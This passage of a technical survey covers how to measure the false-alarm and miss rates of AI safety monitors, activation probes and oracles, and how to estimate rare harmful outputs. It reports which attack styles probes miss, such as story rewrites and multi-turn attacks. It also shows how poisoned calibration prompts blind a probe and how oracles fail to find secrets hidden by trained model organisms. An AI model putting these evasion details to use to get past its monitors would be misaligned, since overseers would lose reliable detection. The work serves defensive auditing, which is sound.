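The false-alarm limit applies to whichever unit the operator calibrates on. A 5% rate per alarm opportunity compounds to 40.1% per task over ten independent opportunities. To keep the rate per task at 5%, the rate per opportunity would have to fall to 0.51%. Certifying that lower rate would take 585 independent negatives.

Gao avoids this conversion by calibrating on the highest score among each task's harmless opportunities. For a 5% limit, 59 harmless tasks are enough. With ten opportunities each, these tasks contain about as much data as the 585 separate negatives, but the result holds even if alarms within a task depend on each other.

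Grouping more opportunities into one unit changes detection as well as false alarms. In AgentDojo, when Gao used one attempt per case, the text-only monitor caught 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% false-alarm limit. With ten attempts per case and a newly calibrated threshold, it caught 2 of 38. The highest of ten harmless scores tends to be higher than a single one, so the threshold rises. The set of positive cases also changes, which accounts for some of the difference. Gao intended the ten-attempt version as a stress test for systems that retry a task, so its rates do not apply to an agent that tries once.

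### Rates from larger systems

Production monitors have far more negatives to calibrate on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates on validation data, rather than fixing a false-alarm limit. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The table gives test results for the probe they selected.

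| Test data | Listed size | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 33,132 | False alarm | 0.7% |
| Ordinary coding requests in very long prompts | 812 | False alarm | 1.2% |
| Short attack requests | 918 | Miss | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 320 | Miss | 26.3% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 1,718 | Miss | 3.0% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | 17,108 | Miss | 2.4% |
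| Attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | 431 | Miss | 42.5% |

Some of these sample sizes overstate the evidence. Kramár and colleagues made the 17,108 jailbreak prompts by applying a list of jailbreaks to the same set of harmful requests, so the prompts are not independent. The sample of long attacks also seems to have been much smaller than the 1,718 listed. Nearly all the reported miss rates correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 231, and several could not occur with 1,718. The researchers had removed most of the long attacks because they overlapped with the training data.

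A threshold chosen on short prompts can fail badly on long ones. The ordinary long prompts in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of long ones, because a short harmful request hardly changes the average over a long prompt. A probe that takes the maximum over tokens is prone to false alarms on long prompts, because each additional token is another chance for one. One such probe flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82.1% of ordinary long ones. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which kept both error rates low on long prompts. Several other designs performed about as well, within wide margins of error.

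These results informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. An alarm in such a system can trigger a second check instead of blocking the user, in which case the operator can tolerate more false alarms from the probe. When Kramár and colleagues passed the most uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either classifier alone, although the margins of error were again wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also reports better performance from combining probes with separate classifiers.

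In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) calibrated a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam on whole tasks. Because one false alarm can interrupt an entire session, they set the threshold so that at most 5% of the 3,846 harmless validation records would trigger one. They then tested the probe on 6,282 records of agents at work. A language model had divided each record into chunks and labelled each chunk as harmful or harmless. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of the 3,454 harmless test records.

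The excess over 5% is small enough to be due to chance. Alfano and colleagues did not add a safety margin for sampling error, so the true rate could easily be slightly above the limit. With this many negatives, a margin would have lowered the detection rate only slightly. If the records are independent, Gao's rule would put the threshold at the 170th-highest score and flag about 4.4% of harmless records on average. The detection rate is less certain, because the labels contain the language model's errors and the test leaves out chunks that the model could not clearly classify.

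The same threshold gave different false-alarm rates on other inputs. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but 5.73% of 750 harmless questions about cybersecurity. At the stricter setting, meant to flag 1% of validation records, the rates were 0.09% and 2.00%. A company whose users mostly write ordinary code would therefore see a false-alarm rate far below the nominal rate, while a security firm might see a higher one.

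The miss rate also depends on the unit counted. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. With the probe at the 5% setting, the share of all attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours the attacker sought, at least one successful attempt still went unnoticed, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one. The recorded attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker that adapted to it might do better.

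### When a measured rate expires

A threshold applies to scores from one version of a model. When the developer updates the model, the same prompt produces different activations, so an unchanged probe can give it a different score.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that existing probes mostly kept their performance after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, but often got worse after fine-tuning. Duan recommends retesting monitors after any fine-tuning. However, the criteria for calling a probe outdated were based on AUROC, so they could miss a change that makes the alarm threshold wrong but leaves AUROC the same.

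Such changes are common. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (November 2026) examined 16 updates of public models, two of them on two datasets, making 18 tests. Before each update, they trained a probe and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and they left both unchanged afterwards. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and Duan's criteria flagged none of the 18.

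| Update | False alarms | Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | Down by about 95% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

AUROC does not reflect these changes because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same, but a larger share of harmless prompts exceeds the threshold. Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of harmless scores accounted for most of the movement.

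It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Eight of the eleven large changes came from nine tests whose updates the researchers had not selected by a fixed rule. Most of those updates turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one, and the probe read prompts without the usual chat format. The researchers chose the other nine tests in advance by a fixed rule. Only three of these showed large changes, and several later stages of training barely changed the rate. All the models had at most 9 billion parameters. At a 5% limit, six of the 18 tests, rather than eleven, showed large changes.

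After a model update, the operator can re-estimate the false-alarm rate without new labels by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many exceed the old threshold. If the rate has changed, the operator can use the same prompts to set a new threshold. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim reset the threshold with 1,000 stored prompts, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. They put the threshold near the tenth-highest score, which gives the target rate on average but leaves no safety margin. To certify a 1% limit with 95% confidence, Gao's rule would use the fifth-highest of the 1,000 scores. The rule needs at least 299 prompts to certify that limit.

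Because so few scores determine the threshold, the stored prompts need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, those ten filled the top 1% and pushed the threshold above every harmless prompt's score. The probe then flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

A measured rate therefore no longer holds after any change to the model's weights, even if AUROC stays the same. Changes to the chat format, the system prompt, the probe's layer or the rule for combining scores also alter the scores, so the rate needs to be measured again. The same is true when the inputs change, as the AgentDojo results show. The detection rate also needs to be remeasured, but this requires labelled positives, which are often much harder to find. Resetting the threshold does not restore the earlier detection rate. After the largest change,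 the probe with its reset threshold detected 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update.

### Learning and testing with few positives

A probe can be trained on very few positive examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on one to ten positives to recognise spam emails and dishonest answers from a language model. They compared training sets with as many negatives as positives to sets with 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for dishonesty. For the five best types of probe, the additional negatives raised AUROC by about 0.05 on both tasks, and detection at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. But when the spam probes were tested on text messages instead of emails, detection was 3 points lower with the additional negatives.

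Synthetic positives also helped in small numbers. Doubling the spam examples with GPT-4o mini raised detection by 10 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Using synthetic emails to increase the spam examples ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated emails. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that their results may not carry over to new and complex kinds of misbehaviour.

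Testing requires many more positives than training. Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure detection because they had plenty of additional positives for their test sets. Suppose an operator has found only ten real cases of misbehaviour and uses them all for testing. Even if the probe catches all ten, its miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If the operator trains on five and the probe catches the other five, the miss rate could be as high as 45%. Limiting the miss rate to 5% takes 59 independent positives without a miss, the same as the number of negatives needed for a 5% false-alarm limit.

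The uncertainty is larger still when a probe catches only some of the positives. In AgentDojo, the main monitor detected 20 of 38 positive cases at the 10% limit, and the exact 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 36% to 69%. That interval applies only to cases like those in the test. Real examples of misbehaviour are usually ones that somebody has already noticed, and a probe may be worse at detecting misbehaviour that nobody has noticed.

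## Estimating outputs too rare to observe by random sampling

To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, an auditor needs about three million randomly drawn cases without a failure. Rates this low can still matter. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a one-in-a-million behaviour could occur thousands of times daily. Researchers have developed ways to estimate such probabilities from far fewer runs. The studies below apply them to language models' outputs, but an auditor could use the same designs for an interpretability method's errors.

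### One token in a billion

Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave the problem its current form in a 2024 study. They used three small transformers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. They drew every token independently from a known distribution, so the exact probability of any text could be calculated. The rare event was the model ranking a particular target token as the most likely next token. For each model and kind of text, they chose 256 targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They computed the reference values from 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random texts, but allowed each method only 2^16 (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, random sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

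Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws texts from a proposal distribution that favours the target and then reweights them. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the token probabilities at each position separately. It uses gradients to estimate roughly how much each possible token would raise the target's logit, the score from which the model calculates the target's probability. ITGIS then makes tokens that raise the logit more likely in the next batch and repeats the process. Because ITGIS treats positions separately, it can't favour a combination of tokens, such as two identical tokens at the end.

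Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole texts instead. Its proposal is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x) / T),

where p(x) is the text's original probability, M_t(x) is the target's logit and T controls how strongly the proposal favours high logits. MHIS samples from q by a random walk that replaces one token at a time. It accepts or rejects each change so that, in the long run, texts occur in the right proportions.

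Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random texts, fits a distribution to the activations or logits, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target. Unlike the previous two methods, it does not have to find texts that produce the target. The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference, assumes that the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit is normally distributed. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the tail. In a normal distribution, one case in 3.5 million lies more than five standard deviations above the mean, compared with one in 8,700 in a logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

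Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) instead assumes that each activation can be split into two independent parts, a component along a direction chosen for the target and a remainder. Under this assumption, any component can be combined with any remainder, so 65,536 activations give about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to register an event with a probability of one in a billion. The method ensures that the parts are uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other, which makes the estimate wrong.

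Both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD, and Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than giving the same answer for every target. ITGIS did best on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

### Why ARC still favours extrapolation

ARC nevertheless considers extrapolation more promising. According to its *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, more advanced sampling methods might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, but the team did not implement them because it was more interested in extrapolation.

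A search for inputs that cause a rare output can fail even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is practically impossible, but treating the output as random gives its probability immediately. Estimating probabilities without finding such inputs could also help in training. Developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause the output and training on them, as adversarial training already does. Extrapolation could work without any such input.

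The hash function shows that extrapolation can succeed where search fails, but not that trained language models contain similar cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a 2026 study of networks with random weights, provides some further evidence. A method that calculates the distribution of activations without sampling did best once the probability being estimated fell below one divided by the number of samples. Ordinary random sampling did worse than every other method, including always answering zero.

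The ranking on ARC's own benchmark also depends on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q here is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that these probabilities would not be available in practice. They propose a loss that remains finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

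They also tested a new method that works in stages. It fits a distribution to the activations and draws samples from it. It then keeps the samples closest to producing the target output, makes altered copies that meet the same cut-off, and repeats with a stricter cut-off. If a tenth of the samples pass at each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. When the loss penalized over- and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate.

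Differences on the rarest targets are partly noise. At a probability of one in a billion, the reference sample would contain only about four hits, giving a relative standard error of 48%. Both approaches also have the weakness that an activation drawn from a fitted distribution may not correspond to any real text.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

In ARC's benchmark, the model always chooses its most likely token, so only the input is random. Chat models usually draw tokens at random, so one prompt can get thousands of harmless answers and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it drew tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests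 received at least one harmful answer.

One paper estimated the probability of a harmful answer by drawing answers from a less safe variant of the model and reweighting them. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling for similar accuracy. However, the reference values came from only 10,000 answers per request, and the comparison left out requests for which none of those answers was harmful. The comparison therefore cannot confirm the paper's smallest estimates, one of which is five in a trillion.

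An accurate rate for one prompt may also generalize poorly to similar prompts. Rewording one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also start from a less safe variant, but they extrapolate instead of reweighting. They blend the next-token logits of the variant and the original model in different proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. When this rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model, so they fit a line and extend it. If the rate is 10% halfway to the original and 1% at 70% of the way, the line predicts about 0.03% for the original. If the logarithm fell twice as fast beyond the 70% point, the true rate would be 0.001%, about 30 times lower,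 and more samples from the blends already measured would not reveal the error.

The reported reduction in the number of answers needed, up to 30-fold, applies to sorting prompts rather than estimating rates. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts that Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100 attempts, and tested how well the method separated those the model complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from the rest. They measured this by AUROC, which would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The method also beat importance sampling, but their importance sampler drew directly from the less safe variant, whereas Angell and colleagues first tune the proposal to bring it closer to the original model.

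Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) achieve the largest efficiency gain, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, by training a modified copy of the model to serve as the proposal. Most of their 300 or more events are simple, such as a particular token appearing anywhere in the output. For such events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times more efficient than random sampling, with training included. The error was still large for GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for these events were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

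These results could be checked because the events were simple. At every step, a language model gives the probability that the target token comes next, so even an output without the token helps to estimate how often it appears. Without these probabilities, a reference value with a 10% relative standard error for a one-in-a-billion event would require about 100 billion outputs. Comparable probabilities are usually unavailable for harmful answers or errors by an interpretability method.

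The savings in these studies are not directly comparable. Random sampling needs more samples to estimate the probability of a rarer event, so a method tested on rarer events can show a larger saving.

### Rare prompts for a model that only returns answers

Reweighting and blending both require access to the model's probabilities, but the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only the model's answers. It uses a second model to define a distribution over prompts, then works through that distribution in stages.

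One rare output is an answer that consists almost entirely of repetition, defined as a repetition score of at least 0.99. In one test of Qwen3-14B, the top tenth of 1,000 random prompts gave answers scoring at least 0.382. The sampler used those prompts to generate related ones whose answers also met this cut-off, then repeated the process with the top tenth of each new set, raising the cut-off to 0.566 and then 0.646. In the fourth set, 41% of answers reached 0.99, so the estimated rate was 0.1³ × 0.41, or 0.041%. The test took 3,700 runs, and the same number of random prompts would produce one or two such answers on average.

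Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates agreed with random sampling in the four settings they compared, but they did not validate estimates of much smaller probabilities. The estimates also depend heavily on the prompt distribution. The estimated probability that Nemotron Nano 9B would write at least 20,000 tokens was 54.5% with one distribution and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

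### Which kind of rarity an audit faces

In an audit of an interpretability method, the rare events are mostly inputs on which the method fails. A probe or a circuit normally gives the same result for the same input, so rerunning it adds no information. Methods that describe activations in words are an exception if they sample the words. They may describe the same activation correctly once and wrongly the next time, so their failure rate has to average over both inputs and descriptions.

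Rare outputs matter when a probe monitors a model's own answers, because the model's randomly sampled outputs are then the probe's inputs. Importance sampling suits this case well, because the auditor can calculate exact weights from the probability the model assigns to each token.

Nobody knows the probability that users will write any given prompt. An auditor could sample from a stored collection of prompts, where each has a known chance of selection. But if the failure rate is one in a million, a collection of a million prompts contains only one failure on average. Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model to define the input distribution instead. The estimated failure rate would then apply to generated prompts, which may differ from those users write.

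### Using the designs to audit a probe or circuit

Applying these designs to interpretability methods goes beyond the published work, and the examples here are illustrations. The rare event is now an input on which the method is wrong.

Suppose an agent leaks a secret in one of every 100,000 answers to a certain prompt, and a probe misses 10% of the leaks. A missed leak then occurs once per million answers. A less safe variant that leaks the secret in 40% of its answers would produce about 400 leaks in 1,000 answers. The auditor runs all these answers through the original model to get the probability of each answer under that model and the activations the probe is meant to read. The variant's own activations are unsuitable because changing a model's weights can change the probe's scores. A text search finds the leaks, and the probe's scores show which ones the probe missed.

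The rate of missed leaks is the sum of their importance weights divided by 1,000. Dividing that by the corresponding rate for all leaks gives the probe's miss rate. If the leaks all have the same weight, the sample contains about 40 misses, and the miss rate is 10% with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

For a circuit, sampling in stages may work better, because the divergence between its output and the full model's can serve as the score. With 1,000 input pairs per stage and a tenth passing each cut-off, six stages would reach errors that occur once per million pairs. This would take about 5,500 pairs in total, since each new stage reuses the 100 that passed the one before. A random sample would need a million pairs to find one such error on average. The stages help only if altering a pair with a moderately large error can produce one with a very large error. If the divergence jumps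 only when two particular names occur together, pairs with moderate errors don't help find the pairs with very large ones.

Extrapolation is harder to use because an activation drawn from a fitted distribution comes with no text, so nobody can check whether the probe's output is correct. This matters less for false alarms, because the auditor can fit the distribution to harmless inputs only, and any score above the threshold is then a false alarm. The estimate still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail, so it does not replace a threshold certified by counting.

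Errors in judging failures are also more serious with importance weights. If a judge wrongly marks one ordinary answer with a weight of 1 as a missed leak in a sample of 1,000, the estimated failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points, which is 1,000 times the true rate in the example. An exact text search avoids this problem. Where the criterion requires judgement, people should check the failures with the largest weights first.

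### When the proposal finds only half the failures

If a proposal almost never draws half of the failures, the estimate will be about half the true rate, with a narrow margin of error, as in the example with 50,000 images. This would happen here if half of the missed leaks were in another language but the less safe variant almost always answered in English. If 10,000 answers included 400 missed leaks, all in English and equally weighted, the estimate would be 0.5 per million, with a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.55.

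The variance formula given by Yang and colleagues explains the narrow interval. Let μ be the true rate, N the number of draws and r the share of the proposal's draws that are failures. Then

Var(μ̂) = (μ² / N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how far the proposal's mix of failures differs from the natural mix. In the example, the true χ² is enormous because the proposal almost never produces half of the failures. But the auditor can calculate it only from the failures in the sample, which all have the same weight, so it appears to be zero. The calculated standard error is then only 5% of the estimate.

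Liu and colleagues measured a similar error. They gave a small story-writing model the start of a story and estimated how often a classifier would score the continuation at least 5 for toxicity. They then lowered the cut-off without drawing new samples. The comparison is between the proposal method of Angell and colleagues and an earlier one called Twisted SMC. The table gives the estimated number of toxic stories per 100,000.

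| Minimum score | Reference | Twisted SMC | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.39 | 4.72 | 4.53 | 4.23 |
| 4.5 | 6.58 | 5.53 | 5.25 | 6.77 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.65 | 7.79 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 28.5 |

Both proposal methods were accurate for the original event, but at the lowest cut-off they estimated only about 40% of the true rate. Their proposals favoured stories scoring at least 5, so they rarely produced the milder stories that also counted at that cut-off.

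Liu and colleagues' own method, the weighted ensemble, draws every token from the original model. At intervals, it groups the unfinished stories by signs of how they are likely to develop. It copies stories in sparse groups, drops some in crowded ones, and divides each group's total weight among the stories that remain. The method needs no proposal specialised for one event, but the saving in samples can be small. On another prompt, the best version in the main comparison needed about half as many samples as random sampling.

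In this experiment, the researchers knew which stories they had added to the event. An auditor may have no idea which failures are missing.

### Checking the weights and the proposal

A common check is the effective sample size, calculated from the weights w_i of the failures:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

With 100 failures of equal weight, the effective sample size is 100. If 99 have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, it falls to about 4. That one failure then accounts for half of the estimate, so the largest weight's share is also useful to report. Either figure can show that the estimate depends on very few cases.

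Neither reveals the missing leaks in the example. The effective sample size is 400, the highest possible for 400 failures, and no failure contributes more than 0.25% of the estimate. Yang and colleagues adjust their training according to the effective sample size, but they warn that it cannot guarantee that the proposal covers all the ways an event can occur. Liu and colleagues tested a version of their method that grouped stories at random. Its effective sample size, calculated over all outputs, was 4,085, compared with about 750 for the others, yet it estimated zero in 91% of runs.

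Another safeguard is the mixture from the image study. Taking a fifth of the answers from the original model keeps every weight at or below 5, if the auditor chooses the model once per answer. Angell and colleagues mix the two models at every token, so every possible answer can still be sampled, but the weights can multiply across tokens. With the same one-fifth share, a ten-token answer could have a weight of almost ten million.

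Hidden failures still rarely appear. If 2,000 of the 10,000 answers come from the original model, the chance that those 2,000 include a missed leak in the other language is one in 1,000.

A second proposal can help if it searches differently. In the example, one that often answers in other languages would find the missing leaks, and the two estimates would disagree, showing that something was wrong. The auditor could then draw from both proposals and calculate the weights from the combined distribution. But agreement between the estimates is weak evidence that they are right if both proposals rely on the same search signal. Yang and colleagues stress that this signal should favour all the ways an event can occur, even if it also favours many harmless outputs. The extra harmless outputs only waste samples, but a type of failure that the signal misses may never appear.

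Importance sampling gives a lower bound that holds even if the proposal is poor. The estimate cannot be negative, and its average over repeated samples is at most the true rate. By Markov's inequality, it has at most a 5% chance of being at least 20 times the true rate. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower confidence bound, which in the example is 0.025 missed leaks per million answers. An upper bound still depends on the 2,000 answers from the original model, and is about 1,500 per million if none contains a missed leak.

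## Methods tested on models whose hidden answers are known

Measuring a miss rate requires cases that the auditor already knows to be real. A text search can find such cases when an agent leaks a secret, but not when a model has a goal it never mentions. When an interpretability method reports no hidden goal, there may be none, or the method may have missed it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes the same problem for misaligned behaviour in general: when it arises naturally, the ground truth is often unknown and confounding variables are hard to control.

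Researchers fine-tune an ordinary model to withhold a piece of information, follow a rule or behave in a certain way, and then test whether the method finds what they trained into it. They call such models "model organisms". *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses 33 of them. Twenty were trained to treat a false fact as true, six were trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, six were trained not to reveal a word, and one was trained on sequences of numbers that led it to favor cats in its answers.

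### Twenty secret words

An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests a version that receives activations from the last ten tokens of a prompt. The oracle's own prompt contains ten placeholder tokens, and the software adds the rescaled activations to the oracle's own activations at those positions. The oracle then answers a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

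The study covers four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each oracle was tested on 20 target models, each trained to hint at one word, such as "moon" or "rock", without writing it. Every target model received 100 prompts, and the oracle answered three differently worded questions for each prompt. Each method of obtaining answers therefore produced 20 × 100 × 3 = 6,000 answers per oracle.

Checking these answers requires no judge. The text never contains the secret word, so a correct answer has to come from the activations. Without them, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, and it could be right at most 5% of the time. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that in other tests, an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone.

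Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of getting an answer and a confidence in it. The table gives the range across the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and the share of correct answers. AUROC here measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
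| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 4–26 points | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 6–18 points | 0.72–0.89 |
| A number that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 56–78 points | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 7–43 points | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice among the 20 words | 53–65% | 8–13 points | 0.92–0.96 |

The written number is useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong.

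The miss rate is 57% to 78% when the oracle answers freely and 35% to 47% when it has to choose from the list. In nearly all the wrong free answers, the oracle named none of the 20 words and instead wrote "secret", "password" or nothing. Forced choice found the right word in 32% to 48% of these cases, so the oracle could often extract information that its free answers left out. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates, so the free-answer miss rates are the relevant ones.

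### What 6,000 answers are worth

The 300 answers about one word all concern the same target model, so they are not independent. The loss of information depends on how similar they are. Suppose there are k groups of m answers, n = km in total. Each answer has variance σ², two answers in the same group have correlation r, and answers in different groups are independent. The sum of one group's answers then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ², because a group contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Adding up the k groups and dividing by n² gives the variance of the overall average:

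Var = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor in brackets, called the design effect, is the ratio of the variance to what it would be with n independent answers. The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect. With m = 300 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.1 = 30.9, so 6,000 answers have an effective sample size of about 194. It would be 6,000 if r were 0 and 20 if r were 1.

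Torrielli and colleagues give the accuracy for each word for the method based on 20 sampled answers, and the correlation in this study can be estimated from these figures. It is roughly the variance of the words' accuracies divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, that is 0.043/0.24, or 0.18. The last two columns compare the 95% interval for accuracy if all answers were independent with the interval if each word counts as one unit.

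| Oracle | Accuracy | r | Effective sample size | Interval, by answer | Interval, by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 0.18 | 112 | 39.0–41.5% | 31–50% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.5% | 0.09 | 220 | 21.4–23.5% | 17–28% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 0.26 | 75 | 20.8–22.9% | 12–32% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.9% | 0.08 | 243 | 41.7–44.2% | 36–50% |

The intervals by word are five to ten times as wide. The Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" in 83% of cases and "rock" in 12%, while the Gemma-2-9B oracle never found "wave" or "song" in 600 attempts. "Rock" was one of the easiest words for Gemma-3-27B, at 59%, so a word's difficulty depends on the oracle. Each word also has only one target model per oracle, so it is impossible to tell whether low accuracy comes from the word or the training run. Training two target models per word would separate these effects.

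Asking more questions about the same words would add little precision. With 20 words and r = 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.1 = 200, and 30 questions per word would already give 154. Spreading the 6,000 questions over 200 words would raise the effective sample size to about 1,540. That would require 180 more target models, and the larger models in the study take about two hours each on one processor.

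Even if an oracle's most common answer were right for all 20 words, it could still be wrong for up to 14% of similar words, by the zero-failure formula at 95% confidence. Ruling out a 5% failure rate would take 59 words with no failures.

### Resampling whole words and crossed factors

The design effect applies to averages such as accuracy, but resampling is easier for a statistic like the AUROC. To get its main confidence intervals, the study draws 6,000 single answers with replacement, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this 1,000 times. This method treats the answers as independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow. For example, forced choice on Qwen3-8B has an AUROC of 0.940, with an interval of 0.934 to 0.946.

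An appendix repeats the comparison of methods with two other schemes. One draws 20 words with replacement and keeps all 300 answers about each, so a word drawn twice contributes 600 answers. This preserves the similarity among answers about the same word, but it keeps the same prompts and questions every time. All the words share these prompts and questions, much as the pairs in the circuit grid share clean and corrupted inputs, so an unusually easy question raises the accuracy for every word.

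The other scheme draws words, prompts and questions separately, each with replacement, and keeps every combination of the three. It reflects the fact that the variance of the overall accuracy has several parts:

Var ≈ V_word/20 + V_prompt/100 + V_question/3 + smaller terms,

where each V is the variance between the items of that kind. The smaller terms come from particular combinations, such as a question that works badly for one word. Because the study has only three questions, even modest differences between them can matter. Three are also too few to measure such differences well, and one resample in nine contains the same question three times.

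The ranking of the methods was stable under both resampling schemes. Forced choice had a higher AUROC than the probability of the written answer in every resample by word, and in at least 98% of the crossed resamples for each oracle. Rankings can be this stable even when accuracies are uncertain, because all the methods are tested on the same words. A hard word lowers every method's score, so its effect partly cancels out in the comparison. The appendix reports only how often each ranking held, so intervals for the individual methods are still needed.

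Shared words also affect how well a calibration carries over to other answers. The researchers used a common two-parameter method to rescale the Qwen3-8B oracle's answer probabilities. When they fitted it on half of the labelled answers and tested it on the other half, with the same 20 words in both, the calibration error fell to 1.8 points. When they fitted it on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the error was 12.8 points. Some of that gap arose because the ten test words happened to be harder, but an auditor faces the same risk with any new secret.

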